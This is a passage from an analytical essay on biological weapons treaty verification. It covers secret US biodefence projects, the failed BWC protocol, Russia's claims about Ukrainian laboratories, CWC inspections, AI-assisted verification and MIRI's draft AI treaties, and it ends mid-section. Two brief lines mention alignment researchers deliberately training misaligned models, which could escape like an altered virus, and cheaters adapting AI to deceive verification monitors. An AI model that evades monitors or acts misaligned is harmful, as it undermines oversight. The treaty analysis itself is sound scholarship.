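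The exemption may have increased suspicion on the Soviet side as well. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the secret police told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans had continued the work, usually saying that it had moved to universities and companies. American agencies had encouraged this idea for a while by using a double agent to pass false reports of a continuing secret programme. Leitenberg thinks the deception had no effect on Soviet decisions, but a treaty that allows secret defensive research makes such stories hard to disprove.

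The exemption probably mattered more in South Africa than in the Soviet Union. Project Coast needed funding from generals who were worried about Angola, and the need for protection persuaded them to provide it. If they had been explicitly asked to approve a programme for poisoning political opponents, some might have refused, or at least asked to see the accounts. This is speculation, since the same government ran death squads, but the commission's finding of negligence suggests that many of the generals never faced that choice.

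Leaving the exemption unsupervised was a bigger mistake than granting it. Britain's original draft of the BWC banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they settled the final text. The research ban would have been hard to apply, for the same reasons that defensive research is hard to judge. On-site checks would have been more useful. They might still have missed hidden sites, but the Soviet leadership seems to have taken the threat of inspection seriously. The Politburo began to discuss destroying its weapon stocks in November 1986, after the CWC negotiations had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, though it planned to keep the rest of the programme.

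## Three secret American biodefence projects

Soviet and South African officials used defence as a cover for weapons work. The American case is harder to judge, because the officials involved seem to have believed that their work was defensive. On 4 September 2001, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described secret American research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build biological weapons. The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001).

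The work had begun under Bill Clinton, and the new George W. Bush administration planned to expand it. Critics disputed its legality and objected to its secrecy, but they did not claim that the United States was preparing an attack.

### What the agencies built and planned

In 1997 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) started a project called Clear Vision to find out how much harm a small Soviet germ bomb could do. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy these bombs. Its spies tried and failed to get one, so the agency had a copy built. Battelle, a non-profit contractor in Ohio, tested how well the copy spread a harmless substitute for germs. Intelligence officials said the copy lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb needs.

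The CIA's lawyers approved Clear Vision because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after work had begun. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found no breach of the BWC. After the tests ended in 2000, officials debated the question again and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty banned even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

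The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Project Bacchus in 1999 and 2000 to find out whether terrorists could build a germ factory unnoticed, using equipment on open sale. Its experts assembled a small plant in the Nevada desert and studied what signs might reveal such a plant. The plant made about two pounds of harmless bacteria, according to the security scholar Enemark in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

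The Pentagon did not tell the White House about the Bacchus plant. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke claimed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that all the research had gone through legal review, but Miller and colleagues describe no separate review of Bacchus.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) ran Project Jefferson, a wider study of possible surprises in chemical and biological warfare. The disputed part was a plan to recreate a genetically altered form of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that this form overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to give its troops a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the altered anthrax. It asked Russia for a sample but had not received one by September 2001.

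The CIA had considered copying the Russian anthrax but hesitated because it had no specific report that anyone was turning the strain into a weapon. The DIA took over the plan in early 2001. Pentagon lawyers found that the plan complied with the BWC, and Battelle was to make a gram or less. Enemark writes as if the project had already produced the strain, but Clarke told reporters that nobody in the United States had made it. Officials intended to go ahead after further legal reviews and briefings to Congress.

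Before the newspaper revealed the three projects, the United States had not included any of them in its yearly returns to other BWC members. The arms control researcher Tucker wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that the Bush administration seemed to think the returns covered only the Defense Department. That would excuse the omission of Clear Vision, a CIA project, but not that of Bacchus, a Defense Department project. The omission of the anthrax plan is less serious because the DIA took it up only in 2001, and the return for that year was not yet due.

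### Testing the projects against Article I

The government's legal argument depended on purpose. One official told the New York Times that the BWC allowed research on both microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes". But Article I makes that exception only in its first paragraph, which covers agents and toxins. The second paragraph bans weapons and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", without a protective exception.

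Enemark argues that "designed" describes the object, regardless of what its owner intends to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, the CIA's good intentions were irrelevant because the agency had copied a device that Soviet engineers designed for war. Critics cited by Tucker add that if defensive purposes could justify delivery devices, a government could collect every component of a biological weapon and call it research, and nobody could judge whether it was complying.

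The treaty text supports the critics, though less completely than Enemark claims. He writes that intent plays no part in the second paragraph, yet the phrase "hostile purposes" implies intent. The CIA could say that its engineers designed their model to measure a threat, but the model was useful only because it behaved like the Soviet original. The words "or in armed conflict" also weaken the CIA's case, since they cover a device designed to work in a war, whether or not its owner is the aggressor.

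The missing fuse is a better defence. A model that cannot work as a bomb is arguably not a weapon, and the treaty does not define how complete a device must be to count as one. But the ban also covers "equipment" and "means of delivery", and the CIA had copied enough of the bomblet to test how it spread its contents. If leaving out the fuse made the rest lawful, a government could perfect everything else in peacetime and add fuses in a crisis. Testing with a harmless substitute is also a weak defence, because the ban depends on what a device is designed to carry. Clear Vision probably broke the treaty, although a careful lawyer could disagree.

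The American criminal law that bans biological weapons exempts delivery systems as well as agents when they serve protective purposes. Enemark suggests that this exemption, which is wider than the convention's, persuaded officials that the project was legitimate. It might protect a CIA scientist from prosecution in the United States, but a government cannot loosen its obligations to other countries by passing a domestic law.

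People who knew the treaty's history disagreed about whether it allowed the secret work. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators, said the BWC was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, according to Enemark. But he also told the New York Times that research on munitions could be justified, depending on the details, and that the secret work as reporters described it was "foolish, but not illegal". Brugger (2001) reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation".

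Bacchus is easier to defend. Enemark thinks the plant might count as equipment designed for hostile use, but a plant that grows germs produces an agent and does not "use" it as a bomb does. The second paragraph therefore fits it poorly, and two pounds of harmless bacteria hardly violate the first. Bacchus was dangerous because of what it taught. The reporters who revealed the project judged that the same equipment could have made enough anthrax for a deadly attack.

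The anthrax plan comes under the first paragraph, where purpose does count. Enemark considers it probably lawful, because the Pentagon wanted a tiny amount of a strain already described in a scientific journal in order to test a protective vaccine. Defending the plan, Clarke said the BWC makes clear that a country may hold "small, limited quantities" of a known agent, but the treaty contains no such phrase.

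American officials had once defined defensive work more narrowly. Guidelines that the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, issued in 1975 allowed "vulnerability studies" and the development of masks, filters and detectors. According to Tucker, they did not authorise creating new pathogens or weapon techniques to assess a threat. In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's main biodefence laboratory, told the Senate that the BWC prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By 2001 the government counted considerably more work as defensive, although the treaty had not changed.

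### Secrecy and self-review

The projects were secret within the government as well as abroad. Miller and colleagues report that nobody briefed Clinton on them, though he took a close interest in germ weapons, and that his White House did not know their full extent. A former senior official conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking whether the projects were consistent with the country's arms control promises.

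The Pentagon kept the research secret so that an enemy could not learn from it where American defences were weak. But when reporters asked Clarke whether the disclosures had done any harm, she said she did not think so. Tucker wanted the United States to list all its biodefence projects, including the secret ones, in its yearly returns and leave out only the sensitive technical details.

The wish for secrecy also seems to have affected the treaty. Weeks before the disclosures, the Bush administration had rejected the draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the BWC. Officials told the New York Times that the need to protect such projects was a significant reason. Clarke answered "Absolutely not" to the suggestion, but then complained that the protocol would reveal American biodefence capabilities and make biodefence very hard. Under the protocol, inspectors could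 probably have visited sites including Battelle's laboratory in Ohio.

Other governments said little in public. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The official also expected the attacks of 11 September to reduce criticism of American proposals for the treaty. Leonard thought an arguable, marginal violation rarely becomes a big issue unless some country takes it up for other reasons. The political consequences were therefore probably too minor to discourage similar projects.

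The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people soon afterwards helped raise yearly US federal spending on civilian biodefence from $414 million to the $7.6 billion the administration requested for 2005. In April 2004 a presidential directive ordered a national assessment of new biological threats every two years. The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a new centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, was to do much of the laboratory work on threat characterisation.

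In 2004, according to Tucker, each agency still judged whether its own biodefence work complied with the BWC. The Defense Department's Compliance Review Group did not answer to the State Department, which leads on interpreting arms control treaties. A planned national board on the security of biological research would only advise and could not examine work that was classified from the start.

Tucker worried that lawyers whose agencies had money at stake would face pressure to find loopholes, so he proposed a board drawn from several departments. Clear Vision partly supports him, since the strictest reading of the treaty came from the State Department, which did not run the project. But a review by several departments had already approved the project. A mixed board makes objections more likely, but they can still be overruled.

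### Rules on dangerous pathogen research since 2025

The United States has recently tightened its rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The rules came out of a debate about laboratory accidents and pandemics rather than BWC compliance, but they are relevant here because they classify experiments mainly by their likely results. Wissinger (2015), in *The BWC Gray Area*, points out that the treaty offers no objective test of a researcher's intent. A test based on results partly avoids that problem.

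Institutions had prepared for a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Donald Trump signed an order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that called for a replacement within 120 days and for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was still paying for risky work on viruses. The government released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

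*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could cause serious harm to society and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it defeat a vaccine and helping it spread. The 2025 order covered only research that sought or achieved such an outcome, but the new policy also covers research that carries a substantial risk of one, even if the scientists neither want the result nor get it.

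A plan like the DIA's, to make anthrax that might defeat a vaccine, matches one of the seven outcomes. Federal funding for it would depend on the possible harm, and under the policy any help with medical countermeasures should be weighed against that harm. The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing countermeasures. A defensive purpose therefore no longer excuses the experiment, but it still counts in its favour.

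Research that could lead to one of these outcomes goes to a single national review body, whose members must have no conflict of interest. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists certified that their work was not covered. Scientists who find that their work may now be covered must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years.

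The policy also covers government laboratories and has no general exemption for the military. Agency heads can request a faster review, normally within 30 days, if the research is "critical to national security" and they expect its benefits to exceed its risks. This gives the review body the least time in the cases where secrecy is likely to be greatest.

The policy would probably not have touched Clear Vision or Bacchus, because it covers only agents that can cause harm and both projects used harmless substitutes. The expertise it requires of the review body includes ethics, law enforcement and biodefence, but not treaty law. For now, it places few restrictions on research without federal funding, and it prohibits purely computational work only if a foreign country or institution of concern takes part.

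Judging research by its results also causes disputes. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that all the agencies use the same objective criteria. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar difficulty. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard required them to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble entries on a list. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

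### How honest research can prompt imitation

The anthrax plan began as a reaction to Russian research. The Russian scientists said their experiment was peaceful, but the Pentagon could not confirm this and had no sample to examine, so it planned to make the strain itself. A Russian officer who read about the plan in September 2001 would have had much the same reason for alarm, since an American military contractor was preparing to make anthrax that might defeat a vaccine. Even if both governments were sincere, two laboratories would have been able to make the strain instead of one.

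Tucker calls this a biological security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Governments can see each other's abilities more easily than their intentions, so they tend to respond to the abilities. The United States did so in 2005, when the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme and noted that Chinese military scientists had published research on how germs survive and spread in air. A year earlier, the deputy director of the new American biodefence centre had summarised its tasks in a talk as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe a weapons programme. The summary is poor evidence of what the centre later did, but foreign analysts often have little other evidence.

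It is harder to show that American work led any particular country to start or enlarge a programme. Pandora Report (2024) describes satellite images of ten new buildings at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military biological site, including some with features of laboratories for very dangerous pathogens. Russia may have built them because it feared American research, or it may have wanted them anyway.

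Threat characterisation can also create a danger that no enemy has thought of. In 2003 government-funded scientists at Saint Louis University repeated a published experiment that had made a mouse virus deadlier, and found that a combination of drugs could treat it. The finding was useful because the virus is related to smallpox. The scientists later made the same change to a related virus that infects people, reportedly to learn how hard it would be to do this to smallpox. Enemark warns that a country working this way could end up in an arms race with itself, inventing new threats in order to defend against them.

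A virus altered for defensive research is no safer than the same virus altered for use as a weapon, because it can still escape from the laboratory or be stolen by an employee. The same objection applies to alignment researchers who deliberately train a misaligned AI model to study it.

Officials did accept some limits. Gerald Parker of the Department of Homeland Security said that the new biodefence centre would not make pathogens more harmful just to explore "what-if" questions, but might have to do so if it had validated information that somebody else already had. Tucker proposed a stricter rule, under which the president would publicly renounce making more dangerous microbes to study possible threats, and would personally authorise any test of vaccines or drugs against microbes that another country had already altered. This rule would have barred the second Saint Louis experiment but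 might have allowed the anthrax plan. The president would still have had to decide how far to trust the evidence that the altered Russian anthrax existed, which was mainly a conference talk and a journal article.

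## Disputes over whether a laboratory is defensive

A government that suspects a foreign biodefence laboratory usually has no way to get inside it. From 1995 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol to the treaty that would have let international inspectors into some of these laboratories. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed in the summer of 2001.

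### What the draft protocol required

The members' negotiating mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that were "reliable" but also "as non-intrusive as possible". These aims were hard to combine because a visitor to a biodefence laboratory would often learn most from the rooms and records the owner most wants to protect.

The negotiators, known as the Ad Hoc Group, began with declarations. One draft of their protocol (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) would have required each member to file one soon after the protocol took effect and then every year, with a separate heading for biological defence programmes. A later draft tried to define such programmes, which the BWC itself does not do.

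On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a 210-page compromise. The session that discussed it ended in applause, as Rissanen (2001) describes in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*. Under Tóth's text, a country with a biodefence programme would have had three main duties:

- It would declare the programme and its main sites every year, as a legal obligation.
- It would admit inspectors from a new organisation to declared sites that they picked at random. These visits would be short, and the host would decide how much to show.
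- It would accept an investigation of a particular site if another member suspected a violation and the organisation's council approved.

### Why the United States rejected it

On the morning of 25 July 2001, two more governments spoke in favour of the protocol. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, then said the United States would not support the text "even with changes", according to the Acronym Institute.

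Mahley's first objection to the biological weapons protocol was that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same fermenters, and a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to declare the building that housed it. A visit that found no violation might give other governments false assurance.

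An example with invented numbers shows how little a visit might reveal. Suppose other governments think there is a 10 per cent chance that Varnia, the fictional country used earlier, has a weapons programme. If it has one, inspectors who visit a declared laboratory have a 30 per cent chance of seeing something suspicious, because most of the weapons work is done elsewhere. If it doesn't, the chance is still 20 per cent, because defensive laboratories also have locked rooms and poorly kept records. A clean visit should then lower the governments' estimate to about 9 per cent, and a suspicious one should raise it only to about 14 per cent.

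Mahley's second objection was that the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which agents American detectors miss or which diseases the army cannot treat. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of bacteria, and a visitor could carry away a sample on a swab.

Supporters accepted that the protocol was imperfect. James Leonard, the former BWC negotiator, argued that completing it would still serve American interests and improve the country's security. He was testifying at the 10 July congressional hearing for which Mahley (2001) wrote *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

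The protocol's yearly declarations would give governments an account to compare with their own intelligence, so the case for it did not depend on inspectors catching a cheating state during a two-day tour. Such a state would have to keep its declarations consistent from year to year or move the work to a hidden site, which would cost money and leave other traces. To protect secrets, the host could limit what visitors saw, and chemical companies already admitted OPCW inspectors on similar terms.

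The false-assurance objection is strong against random visits but weak against the protocol as a whole. A visit would have misled only governments that read too much into it, and the United States could have avoided that mistake. The objection about secrets is harder to assess because it conflicts with the first. Giving the host more control over access would have protected more secrets but made the visits even less informative, while stricter inspections would have revealed more but put more secrets at risk. No revision could have fully met both objections, which may be why Mahley ruled out changes.

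Six weeks later the New York Times revealed the three secret American projects. Under the protocol, the United States would have had to declare this kind of work, argue that it fell outside the definition of biodefence, or file a false declaration. The American government would probably have found it much harder to lie on a legally binding form than the Soviet government had. The protocol might therefore have been more effective at exposing a government that was secretive but basically honest than one that was determined to cheat.

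Besides US opposition, the talks faced a dispute among governments over export controls, which some developing countries regarded as discriminatory. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues (2025), in *BWC Article X*, describe the dispute as fiercely divisive and suggest it may have held up other issues. The talks might have failed later even if Mahley had accepted the text.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

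The failure left BWC members with the two procedures in the original treaty. Russia used both in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, to accuse the United States and Ukraine of violating Article I at Ukrainian public health laboratories.

The American government had openly supported laboratories in Ukraine since 2005, through a Defense Department programme that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons materials. The money paid for safer storage of dangerous organisms and better detection of outbreaks. Russia claimed this was a cover for weapons work. It cited the organisms in the laboratories' collections, the military source of the funding, studies of diseases that birds and bats carry, and an American patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes.

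None of this is good evidence of a weapons programme. A public health laboratory needs samples of the diseases it has to recognise, and birds and bats spread infections naturally. A patent doesn't show that a government built the device it describes. The military funding is the most suspicious item on the list, but it fits the programme's stated origin. Shearer and colleagues note that the three governments involved in such partnerships, including Georgia's, also point to their years of public documentation of the work. Biopreparat and Project Coast had no comparable public record.

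Russia first asked for a consultative meeting under Article V. Members had held only one before, in 1997, over Cuba's accusation about the crop-eating insect. It reached no definite conclusion, partly because the evidence was technically complicated and time had passed.

The 2022 meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Russia presented its questions. The United States and Ukraine answered them and called the accusations disinformation meant to justify the invasion. According to Shearer and colleagues, Australia, Canada, Norway, South Korea and others defended the laboratories as the kind of peaceful cooperation that Article X of the BWC encourages. They also warned that such accusations could deter governments from future partnerships.

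The meeting made decisions by consensus, so Russia could block a finding that the laboratories were lawful, and the United States and Ukraine could block a finding that they were not. The final report recorded the disagreement. Russia said its questions remained unanswered.

In October Russia became the first country to lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. As members, Russia, which made the complaint, and the United States, one of the countries accused, would both have helped judge it.

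The Council voted on 2 November 2022. Russia and China supported the resolution, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the ten other members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so it would have failed even if permanent members had no veto power.

The vote rejected an investigation but did not decide whether the laboratories had broken the treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told the Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, but the UN had no mandate to investigate. The public evidence suggests the accusations are false. Still, no body that both sides accept has examined the laboratories and announced a result, so Russia can keep repeating the claim.

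A voluntary visit can help an accused government but may not satisfy the accuser. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to a laboratory that Russia had accused in similar terms. They reported that the laboratory was open about its work, but Russia declined to take part and did not withdraw the accusation. The visit still gave other governments a reason to disbelieve Russia.

### What the chemical treaty offers

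A CWC member with similar suspicions can ask the accused government for clarification, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, and that government must reply within ten days. The reply may not be useful. In the Navalny case, Russia answered formal questions with questions of its own.

A member can also request a technical assistance visit, in which the OPCW sends experts to help it investigate on its own territory. Britain requested one after the Salisbury poisoning, and Germany did when Navalny was in hospital in Berlin. The experts can reliably identify a poison, but the visit does not give them access to the laboratory that may have made it.

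The third option is a challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site, declared or not, on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop it only if a three-quarters majority, 31 of its 41 members, votes within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

| Procedure | What it provides | What can stop it | Use so far |
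|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article V | A meeting to discuss the accusation | Any member can block an agreed finding | Two formal meetings, in 1997 and 2022 |
| BWC, Article VI | A possible Security Council investigation | One veto, or fewer than nine votes in favour | One complaint, in 2022 |
| CWC clarification | A written reply within ten days | An evasive reply | Several requests |
| CWC technical assistance visit | Expert help in the country that asks | The country that asks can limit the task | Britain, Germany, Ukraine and others |
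| CWC challenge inspection | Inspectors at the accused site | 31 votes on the Executive Council | Never |

The voting rules differ most in how they treat abstentions. Ten countries abstained on Russia's complaint, and the proposal to investigate it failed. If ten members of the Executive Council abstained on a challenge inspection, all 31 other members would have to vote against the inspection to stop it. A government that abstains to avoid offending either side therefore helps block a BWC investigation but helps a CWC inspection go ahead.

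The accused government still has ways to protect its secrets. The OPCW need give only 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, but the government can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which gives it five days in all. During the wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Once inside, they normally have 84 hours. Under a practice called managed access, the government may cover equipment, switch off computers and offer a random selection of rooms instead of the whole building. But if it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

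Five days might be long enough to remove a few grams of nerve agent, but probably not to remove every trace or dismantle a production line. Challenge inspections are therefore better suited to finding a factory than a small stock meant for assassinations.

### Why governments have not used challenge inspections

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the CWC took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of keeping chemical weapons. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of doing so. Britain did not ask to inspect a Russian laboratory after the Salisbury poisonings.

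The most obvious deterrent to requesting an inspection is the risk of finding nothing. If the accuser sent inspectors to the wrong building, the accused government would surely present their clean report as proof of innocence. Choosing the right building requires good intelligence, and naming the building may reveal a spy or an intercepted message, so a government with intelligence that good may prefer to keep watching.

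Retaliation is another concern. If the United States demanded access to a Russian military laboratory, Russia could demand access to an American one. Managed access would reduce the exposure of secrets but not eliminate it. The American law that implements the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. The United States cannot easily insist that others admit inspectors while it keeps this option for itself.

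Accusers can also take easier steps than requesting an inspection, such as publishing intelligence or imposing sanctions, without first convincing anyone at the OPCW. If the Executive Council finds that a member abused the right to an inspection, it can consider making that member pay for it. This is a reasonable defence against harassment, but it also makes a mistaken accusation riskier.

The longer members go without requesting a challenge inspection, the harder it becomes to make the first request. If members had routinely used these inspections in the 1990s to resolve minor doubts, a request today might cause little alarm. After almost thirty years without one, it would look like a very serious accusation. An AI treaty that reserved special inspections for serious suspicions could develop the same problem.

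The right to an inspection may still deter some cheating, since a government that builds a secret plant cannot be certain that nobody will demand one. When foreign inspections looked likely, Soviet leaders discussed destroying their biological stocks. But that threat was new, and the right to an inspection is probably a weaker deterrent after three decades in which nobody has used it.

### The Working Group

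Talks on checking compliance with the BWC resumed slowly. In 2021 an American under secretary of state, Bonnie Jenkins, proposed a new working group, according to CBW Events (2022). The treaty's members created one at their review conference in December 2022. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, science and technology, the yearly returns, and help for poorer countries. Because the group works by consensus, agreement on inspections can depend on settling old disputes about trade and aid.

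The most important proposal on compliance is to set up another group, open to all members. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the group would develop concrete verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones, to detect and deter violations. Members were already negotiating about verification in 1995, and approving the proposal would be an agreement to do so again.

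Other proposals avoid the word "inspection". The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests an international assessment of how well each country carries out the BWC, modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. Giordano suggests voluntary site visits by other countries' experts and a permanent technical body to examine disputed laboratories. Such a body could have given the Security Council an independent opinion on the Ukrainian laboratories. Voluntary visits are easier to negotiate than compulsory ones, but a government with something to hide can decline them.

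### The American AI proposal

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench notes that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that his government published no plan.

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave more detail on 15 December at an American event in Geneva, which UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) advertised. He said AI could help officials prepare their yearly returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace an attack and screen DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but according to The Trench, he did not link verification to AI when he returned to it in his last paragraph. The Trench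 also complains that the speakers avoided questions about how such a system would earn and keep the trust of other governments.

Some of these uses look practical. Software could compare a country's return with its scientists' publications and detect that a laboratory was no longer listed. It could also translate returns that few officials now read. But it would rely on what governments declare or publish, which would not include a secret laboratory's work. It would also have difficulty judging the purpose of published research, such as the Russian papers on epibatidine. Developers would have few confirmed secret programmes to test the system on.

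Specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but none expects it to close the verification gap alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Carnegie article argues that these specialists focused on the technical weaknesses and missed the political signal. This is a fair point, since the United States, which rejected the Biological Weapons Convention's draft verification protocol in 2001, had called for verification at the UN. Giordano is also hopeful about AI but warns that a cheat could adapt the same algorithms to deceive the monitors. Deciding who would control the system is at least as difficult. Russia is unlikely to trust an American system, and it might not trust an international one either, since it has rejected results from OPCW-approved laboratories.

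### Where the talks stand

The Working Group did not finish in December 2025 as planned. Russia then blocked the agenda at the annual meeting of BWC members, according to The Trench. The group made modest progress when it met again in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), and it held another meeting from 17 to 21 August.

The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures at the August session, according to CBW Events. India wanted any verification arrangement to treat all members equally. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. Shortly before the August session, their ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC.

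A Dutch diplomat found a partial compromise by borrowing from Article I. Under it, the proposed group on verification would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery, according to the United Nations transcript. Members provisionally accepted almost all of this part of the text. If the group is formed, governments will at least have a place to discuss how much agent a defensive laboratory can justify.

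The August session ended with a procedural report and no decision on substance. By then delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Any member can withdraw its agreement to every paragraph if the whole draft fails, so the figure makes the draft look closer to adoption than it was. The unresolved parts included sanctions and the role of consensus in the new bodies, and a single government could hold up the whole draft over either.

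The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if members agree, much of the work would remain for the review conference in 2027. The Working Group's chairman wants that conference to put some decisions into effect at once, since members might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032.

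Individual delegates have begun to ask whether a forum other than the BWC would work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which might provide a basis for investigating biological attacks without the BWC's disputes over trade and aid. But the protocol bans only use, so it would not help a government that suspects a foreign laboratory of preparing biological weapons.

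## Draft AI treaties and where they leave alignment research

No treaty yet restricts AI research, so the only wording available comes from drafts by researchers and campaigners. Two of these drafts, both from 2025, are by people at MIRI. Neither exempts alignment research, although MIRI wants that research to succeed before anyone builds superintelligence.

### The two MIRI texts

The earlier draft accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is on the book's website. The later one is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. Both prohibit training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require developers to report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to an international body before they start. Both also limit post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

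The drafters relate these limits to hardware using the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

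The two texts differ more on research. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft restricts "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" if they would raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Article II defines these methods to include a model's design, choice of training data, training algorithms and post-training. It excludes only techniques that do not change the model's weights, such as giving it better instructions.

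The breadth is deliberate, because the drafters fear sudden breakthroughs as well as steady gains. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* points out that a single paper in 2017 made today's language models practical. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the design in that paper, the transformer, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which equals around two years of ordinary progress.

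The November paper restricts only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Both texts divide restricted research into a controlled class, which may continue under monitoring, and a prohibited class.

| Subject | Book version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted research on training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | Gains that "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
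| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Research that Article VIII expressly permits | None | Specific applications, such as medicine and robotics |
| Runs between the two training thresholds | Approved after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency takes longer | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
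| List of approved training techniques | No | Yes, for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Exceptions, including safety evaluations | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | Decision of the technical body, which the United States or China can veto |

The November paper is therefore looser about ideas but stricter about experiments. Suppose an alignment researcher finds a way to make models follow instructions more faithfully that also cuts training costs by a tenth. The book version restricts that work, but under the November text the researcher could argue that a tenth is not "dramatic".

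Under the looser wording, a member could allow twelve inventions that each made training 1.1 times as efficient, judging each too small to matter. Together they would make training about three times as efficient, which is a full year of progress at the historical rate. Scher and colleagues seem aware of this problem, because they say in their commentary on Article VIII that the prohibition should cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". But that is the book's rule, and it doesn't match the article that the commentary is meant to explain. The legality of much alignment research would depend on whether officials followed the article or the commentary.

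### What the articles allow

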